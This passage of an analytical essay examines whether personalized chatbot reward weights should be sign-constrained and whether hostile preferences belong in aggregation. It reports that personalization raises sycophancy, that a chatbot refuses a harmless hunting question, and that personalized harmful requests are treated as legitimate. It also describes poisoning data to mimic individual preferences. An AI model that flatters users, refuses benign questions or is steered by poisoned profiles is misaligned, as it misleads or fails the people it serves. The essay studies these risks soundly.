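Such a formula still needs an accurate measure of how well each person is doing. In the simple setting analysed earlier, the simplex fit for a user with true weights of (0.5, −0.5) is (1, 0). With the longer answers, the model's estimate of this user's result would therefore be 0.8 when the true result is 0, and a search for the worst-off user would miss them. Measuring satisfaction from the user's own held-out choices or ratings avoids this error.

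### Opposition that harms nobody

Many opponents of a value want something that affects only themselves. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, show that developers can already serve one such group, people who want short answers. They trained chatbots on a mixture of helpfulness and a second value, with a weight w that is always positive. The training formula depends on

(1/w) × (β × d − (1 − w) × m)

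Here d measures how far the chatbot has moved towards the more helpful answer in a pair, β is a fixed constant, and m is the difference between the two answers on the second value. Reversing the sign of m trains the chatbot towards less of that value. When Tsoi and Dönmez did this for verbosity, a low w gave more concise answers and a high w gave more helpful ones. In the training data, the more helpful answer was also wordier in 77% of pairs, so a user who wants brevity usually has to give up some helpfulness, which is a reasonable choice to make about their own reading.

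Opposition to a religious or traditional norm can be harmless. Someone who has left a strict religious community may want career advice that gives less weight to obedience and tradition. A negative weight on tradition describes this person correctly, and advice based on it does not harm people who value tradition in their own lives.

People can have good reasons for wanting even offensive language to be filtered less. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) studies chatbots that adapt to how sensitive each user is to toxic language. Filters that are too strict can suppress dialect, replies that challenge abuse, and insults that the targeted group has reclaimed, while controls that are too loose can help people amplify abuse or weaken safeguards. The paper also warns that a user's profile may reflect the toxic content they encountered, or the biases of the toxicity classifier, as much as their real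 sensitivity. It therefore treats personal settings as limited, open to inspection, and subject to wider safety rules.

A wish that others be harmed differs from these cases in who would be hurt, and the sign of the weight doesn't show who that is. A weight of −0.5 on a neighbour's income is the same preference as a weight of 0.5 on the neighbour's losses. If a developer listed "other people's losses" as a value, the sign constraint would admit everyone who wants the neighbour to lose money and exclude everyone who wants the neighbour to prosper. The constraint therefore excludes hostile preferences only if someone has already decided which direction of each value is decent.

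Some norms fall between the two groups because they prescribe how other people should live. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses a religious belief that requires killing someone. He argues that the victim's right to life always takes priority, which limits the weight such beliefs can receive. An AI system can still follow the belief on matters such as diet or dress.

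### The safety case and its limits

The best argument for a sign constraint is that it can rule out some dangerous rewards in advance. Suppose the values are fixed and the developer has chosen them well, including honesty and harmlessness. Rewards are then monotonic, as explained earlier, so no user's weights can make the less honest of two otherwise equal answers score higher. Neither careless clicks nor deliberate sabotage can make the weight on honesty negative, so the developer doesn't have to work out which users are malicious.

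Signed weights lack this protection. Eldagla and colleagues warn that an attacker could use their signed method to poison a dataset so that it seems to contain individual preferences, and that a system personalized with that data would serve its users badly.

The guarantee is limited because a weight of zero is still allowed. In one example for MAESTRO, a user asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, the chatbot refuses to answer, and with all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks and other game. This answer is harmless enough, but a user could set harmlessness to zero for any question.

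Positive weights also allow high helpfulness to make up for low honesty. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 on honesty and 0.5 on helpfulness, while answer B scores 0.2 and 0.7. A user with weights of 0.1 on honesty and 0.9 on helpfulness gives A a reward of 0.54 and B a reward of 0.65, so the dishonest answer wins. Requiring a weight of at least 0.3 on honesty would change the rewards to 0.62 and 0.55, so A would win. But if B's helpfulness rose to 0.9, its reward would be 0.69 and it would win again. To rule out answers below some level of honesty, a developer needs to set a minimum honesty score for each answer.

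The guarantee also depends on each score measuring the value it is named after. When Tsoi and Dönmez trained chatbots for helpfulness and truthfulness on ratings by GPT-4, their evaluation model gave the new answers lower truthfulness scores than before. Many of the answers were long and repetitive, and when the researchers blocked repetition without retraining anything, the scores for both values rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The truthfulness score was evidently measuring repetition as well. Similarly, Eldagla and colleagues found that their directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction. A non-negative weight on either one is therefore little evidence about safety in particular.

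If the bases are learned, the guarantee no longer holds. A learned basis may be a reversed copy of honesty or a mixture that rewards flattery, and a positive weight on it then rewards dishonesty or flattery.

The constraint also makes hostile users indistinguishable from indifferent ones. A signed model would give someone who consistently chooses the more harmful answer a negative weight on harmlessness, so the developer could investigate.

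A negative weight on harmlessness is only a reason to look more closely. A hunter who rejects the refusal in the MAESTRO example would seem to oppose harmlessness, because refusing scores as harmless. False alarms would also outnumber correct ones if hostile users are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are hostile, and the model gives a negative weight to 90 of them and, because of noise, to 5% of the others. Of the 585 users with negative weights, 495, or 85%, would not be hostile.

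### Evidence that personalization can go wrong

Several studies have found that personalization makes chatbots or reward models less safe, but none isolates the effect of the weights' sign. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its safety and reasoning scores on RewardBench fell by up to 20%. The scores barely changed after training on the Reddit summaries, where people mostly agreed.

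These users were not hostile. The simulated users were either copies of ordinary reward models or people with preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The most likely explanation is that training on a narrow set of choices overwrote some of what the models had learned about safety. The models had no list of value weights, so a sign constraint could not have been applied to them.

Chatbots can also go wrong by pleasing people too much. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 13 language models with and without user profiles and memories of past conversations. The added information worsened sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) by an average of 61.7%, needless references to personal details by 45.9%, and the narrowing of answers towards what a user already likes by 41.7%. In a model with explicit weights, sycophancy would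 be a positive weight on agreeing with the user, which a sign constraint permits.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests whether a personalized chatbot is more likely to treat a harmful request as legitimate when it fits what the chatbot has stored about the user. The researchers used a language model to write 1,986 harmful requests, each phrased to suit a particular user's personality and history. They kept every request to one plain sentence, without elaborate tricks for evading safeguards, so that any effect would come from the personalization. The danger comes from the profile as a whole, and it would remain even if every value weight were positive.

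AI systems might also pick up hostility themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists human preferences among the possible sources of spite in AI systems, and suggests filtering out human feedback that could encourage it. One worry is that a less spiteful system may be easier for others to exploit, though the paper suggests this doesn't make the effort counterproductive. Such a filter has to recognize spite, and a model that can't represent negative weights on other people's welfare is poorly suited to that task.

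A direct test would fit signed and non-negative weights to the same users, including some known to be hostile, and compare the harmful answers each version produced. No published experiment seems to have done this.

### Whether malice deserves a place in the sum

Even if the developer has measured a hostile preference correctly, whether it should count is still a moral question, one that philosophers discussed long before chatbots existed. It is most pressing for *utilitarians*, who judge a decision by the total welfare or satisfied preferences it produces.

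In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, John Harsanyi, the economist behind the theorem on group utility described earlier, argues that only people's *true* preferences should count. He holds that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them, but he distinguishes the preferences people reveal in their behaviour from their true ones, which they would have with full information, careful reasoning and a calm mind.

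This correction doesn't remove malice, since a calm and well-informed person may still want to hurt someone. Harsanyi therefore also excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the social sum. He argues that we owe each other help because of goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. A hostile person remains a member of the moral community, and all their other preferences still count.

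According to BLTC Research, Ronald Dworkin separates *personal* preferences, about what I do or get, from *external* preferences, about what other people do or get, and argues that only personal ones should count. If our wishes to be rich each count once, also counting my wish that you be poor would give me extra influence over your share. The same reasoning excludes kind wishes, because counting them would give popular people more than an equal share of attention.

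Suppose a town council can take one unit of welfare from Dan with no material benefit to anyone. Nine neighbours dislike Dan and each have a weight of −0.2 on his welfare, so his loss pleases them by 1.8 units in total. If every preference counts, harming him is a net gain of 0.8 units. If the neighbours are instead fond of Dan and have weights of 0.2, giving him one unit counts as 2.8 units. The council would then choose that over giving two units to Eve, a newcomer nobody has feelings about.

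| Preferences that count | Taking 1 from Dan when disliked | Giving 1 to Dan when liked | Giving 2 to Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.8 | +2.8 | +2 |
| All except hostile ones (Harsanyi) | −1 | +2.8 | +2 |
| Personal ones only (Dworkin) | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Dworkin's rule protects Eve as well as Dan, but it ignores much of what people care about. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that counting a neighbour's concern for Dan doesn't count anybody twice, while discarding it counts the neighbour as less than a full person. Personal and external preferences are also hard to separate in practice. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences that rest on external ones as a separate problem. For example, someone may choose a restaurant because it turns away a group they dislike, which can look like a personal taste in restaurants in choice data.

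The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that we can often "launder" preferences, removing the nasty ones for reasons that the people who hold them would accept. Some people wish they were less envious, so ignoring their envy respects what they want on reflection. People may also agree to give up meddling wishes if everyone else does the same. Goodin even argues that a sadist who enjoys humiliating people implicitly wants public policy to respect their dignity, because humiliating them depends on their having a dignity that others recognize. This argument seems strained, and it doesn't apply to somebody who merely wants a rival to have less money. Goodin accepts that these arguments would not rule out some malice held on principle, and that policymakers would then have to disregard it themselves.

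Goodin also distinguishes filtering the inputs to a decision from filtering its outputs. Legal rights mostly filter outputs, since they forbid certain decisions whatever people want. Laundering filters inputs by refusing to count certain wishes. Goodin prefers input filters because a government that weighs a wish to degrade someone disrespects that person even if it never acts on the wish.

Russell applies these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as far as possible. Such a machine has no separate moral rule to stop it from helping a sadist, so it matters a great deal which preferences count. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), Russell cites Harsanyi's theorem on combining people's preferences and proposes to "zero out" what he calls negative-altruism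 preferences, such as sadism, pride and envy.

### Who decides, and when envy is a complaint

Harsanyi acknowledges that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart opposed excluding hostile preferences. A utilitarian on Smart's side can say that a sadist's pleasure counts like any other, but that the victim's suffering nearly always outweighs it. The example of Dan shows the weakness of relying on this, since nine people with mild dislikes are enough to change the outcome.

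A more practical objection is that somebody has to decide which preferences are malicious. Leonard Nelson had earlier proposed respecting only "legitimate" interests, but Harsanyi concedes that Nelson never gave a clear criterion for them. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward. Without one, whoever builds the system has to decide. A developer who considers equality an obvious good might classify everyone with a negative weight on it as hostile, even though some of them may object only to equal pay for unequal work. Freedman's system, by contrast, gave simulated jurors with such weights an equal vote.

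Envy is the most doubtful item on Harsanyi's and Russell's lists. A person who wants a richer neighbour to have less may be envious, or may think the neighbour got the money unfairly. The weight on the neighbour's income is negative in both cases. Perceived unfairness seems to have been part of the motive in Zizzo and Oswald's money-burning experiment, and about half of Fehr and colleagues' Swiss participants were inequality averse. Setting all negative weights on richer people's income to zero would remove much of the public's opinion on inequality before any decision about taxes or pay is made.

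A better model would add fairness to its list of values, to separate envy from complaints about injustice. If people object only to undeserved income, a positive weight on fair procedure explains their choices, and the weight on the neighbour's income moves towards zero. Separating the two requires data in which some people earned their money and others received it arbitrarily. Without such data, it is safer to leave envy in the sum and rely on rights to protect the people who are envied.

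Pure sadism is an easier case. If someone would pay to hurt a stranger who is poorer, has done nothing to them and can't retaliate, a complaint about fairness can't explain it. The experiments on destroying money suggest that few people behave this way consistently, so little would be lost by excluding their wish, and Harsanyi's argument applies in full.

### Limits before and after fitting

Harsanyi and Russell both propose to disregard hostile preferences that someone has already identified, whereas a sign constraint prevents the model from learning them. The two approaches can also give different weights to a person's other preferences. In the earlier example with two correlated predictors and true weights of −1 and 1, the best non-negative weights were 0 and 0.5. Fitting signed weights first and then setting the negative weight to zero gives 0 and 1. Both methods remove the hostile weight,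 but the constraint also halves the weight on the person's other preference.

The simplex constraint can distort preferences more than setting negative weights to zero after a signed fit. In the earlier example, the simplex constraint made the person who opposed length appear to strongly favor friendliness, whereas setting the negative weight to zero would make that person appear indifferent to both.

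| Design | User who wants short answers | User who wants others harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights on every value | Looks indifferent to length | Looks indifferent to harm |
| Non-negative weights on protected values only | Gets short answers | Looks indifferent to harm |
| Signed weights, with negative ones on protected values then set to zero | Gets short answers | Visible to the developer, but the hostile wish has no influence |
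| Signed weights, with limits on the answers | Gets short answers | Visible to the developer, and can influence only the answers that the limits allow |

The last two designs correspond to Goodin's input and output filters, and they work best together. Setting hostile weights to zero keeps them from affecting a model that many people share. Limits on the answers are still necessary because a user can cause harm without any hostile weight, for instance by caring only about helpfulness. For an assistant that serves one person, these limits provide most of the protection.

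A developer has to apply the filter to the right quantity. For example, ArmoRM's negative weight on verbosity only cancelled the verbosity in its other scores, so setting it to zero would have brought back a bias towards long answers. When scores overlap or the bases are learned, it is better to test the finished reward on pairs of answers that differ only in honesty, and to correct the reward if it ever scores the less honest one higher.

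Restricting the weights during fitting still has some advantages. A rule built into the model applies automatically, whereas a later filter has to be included in every product that uses the model. The rule also avoids storing sensitive data, such as a weight of −0.8 on tradition or religion, which could expose someone to discrimination if it leaked. When nobody plans to investigate hostile users, it is sensible to restrict only the weight on a named value such as honesty to be non-negative, provided the developer has checked the score for that value. There is no comparable reason to restrict the weight on length.
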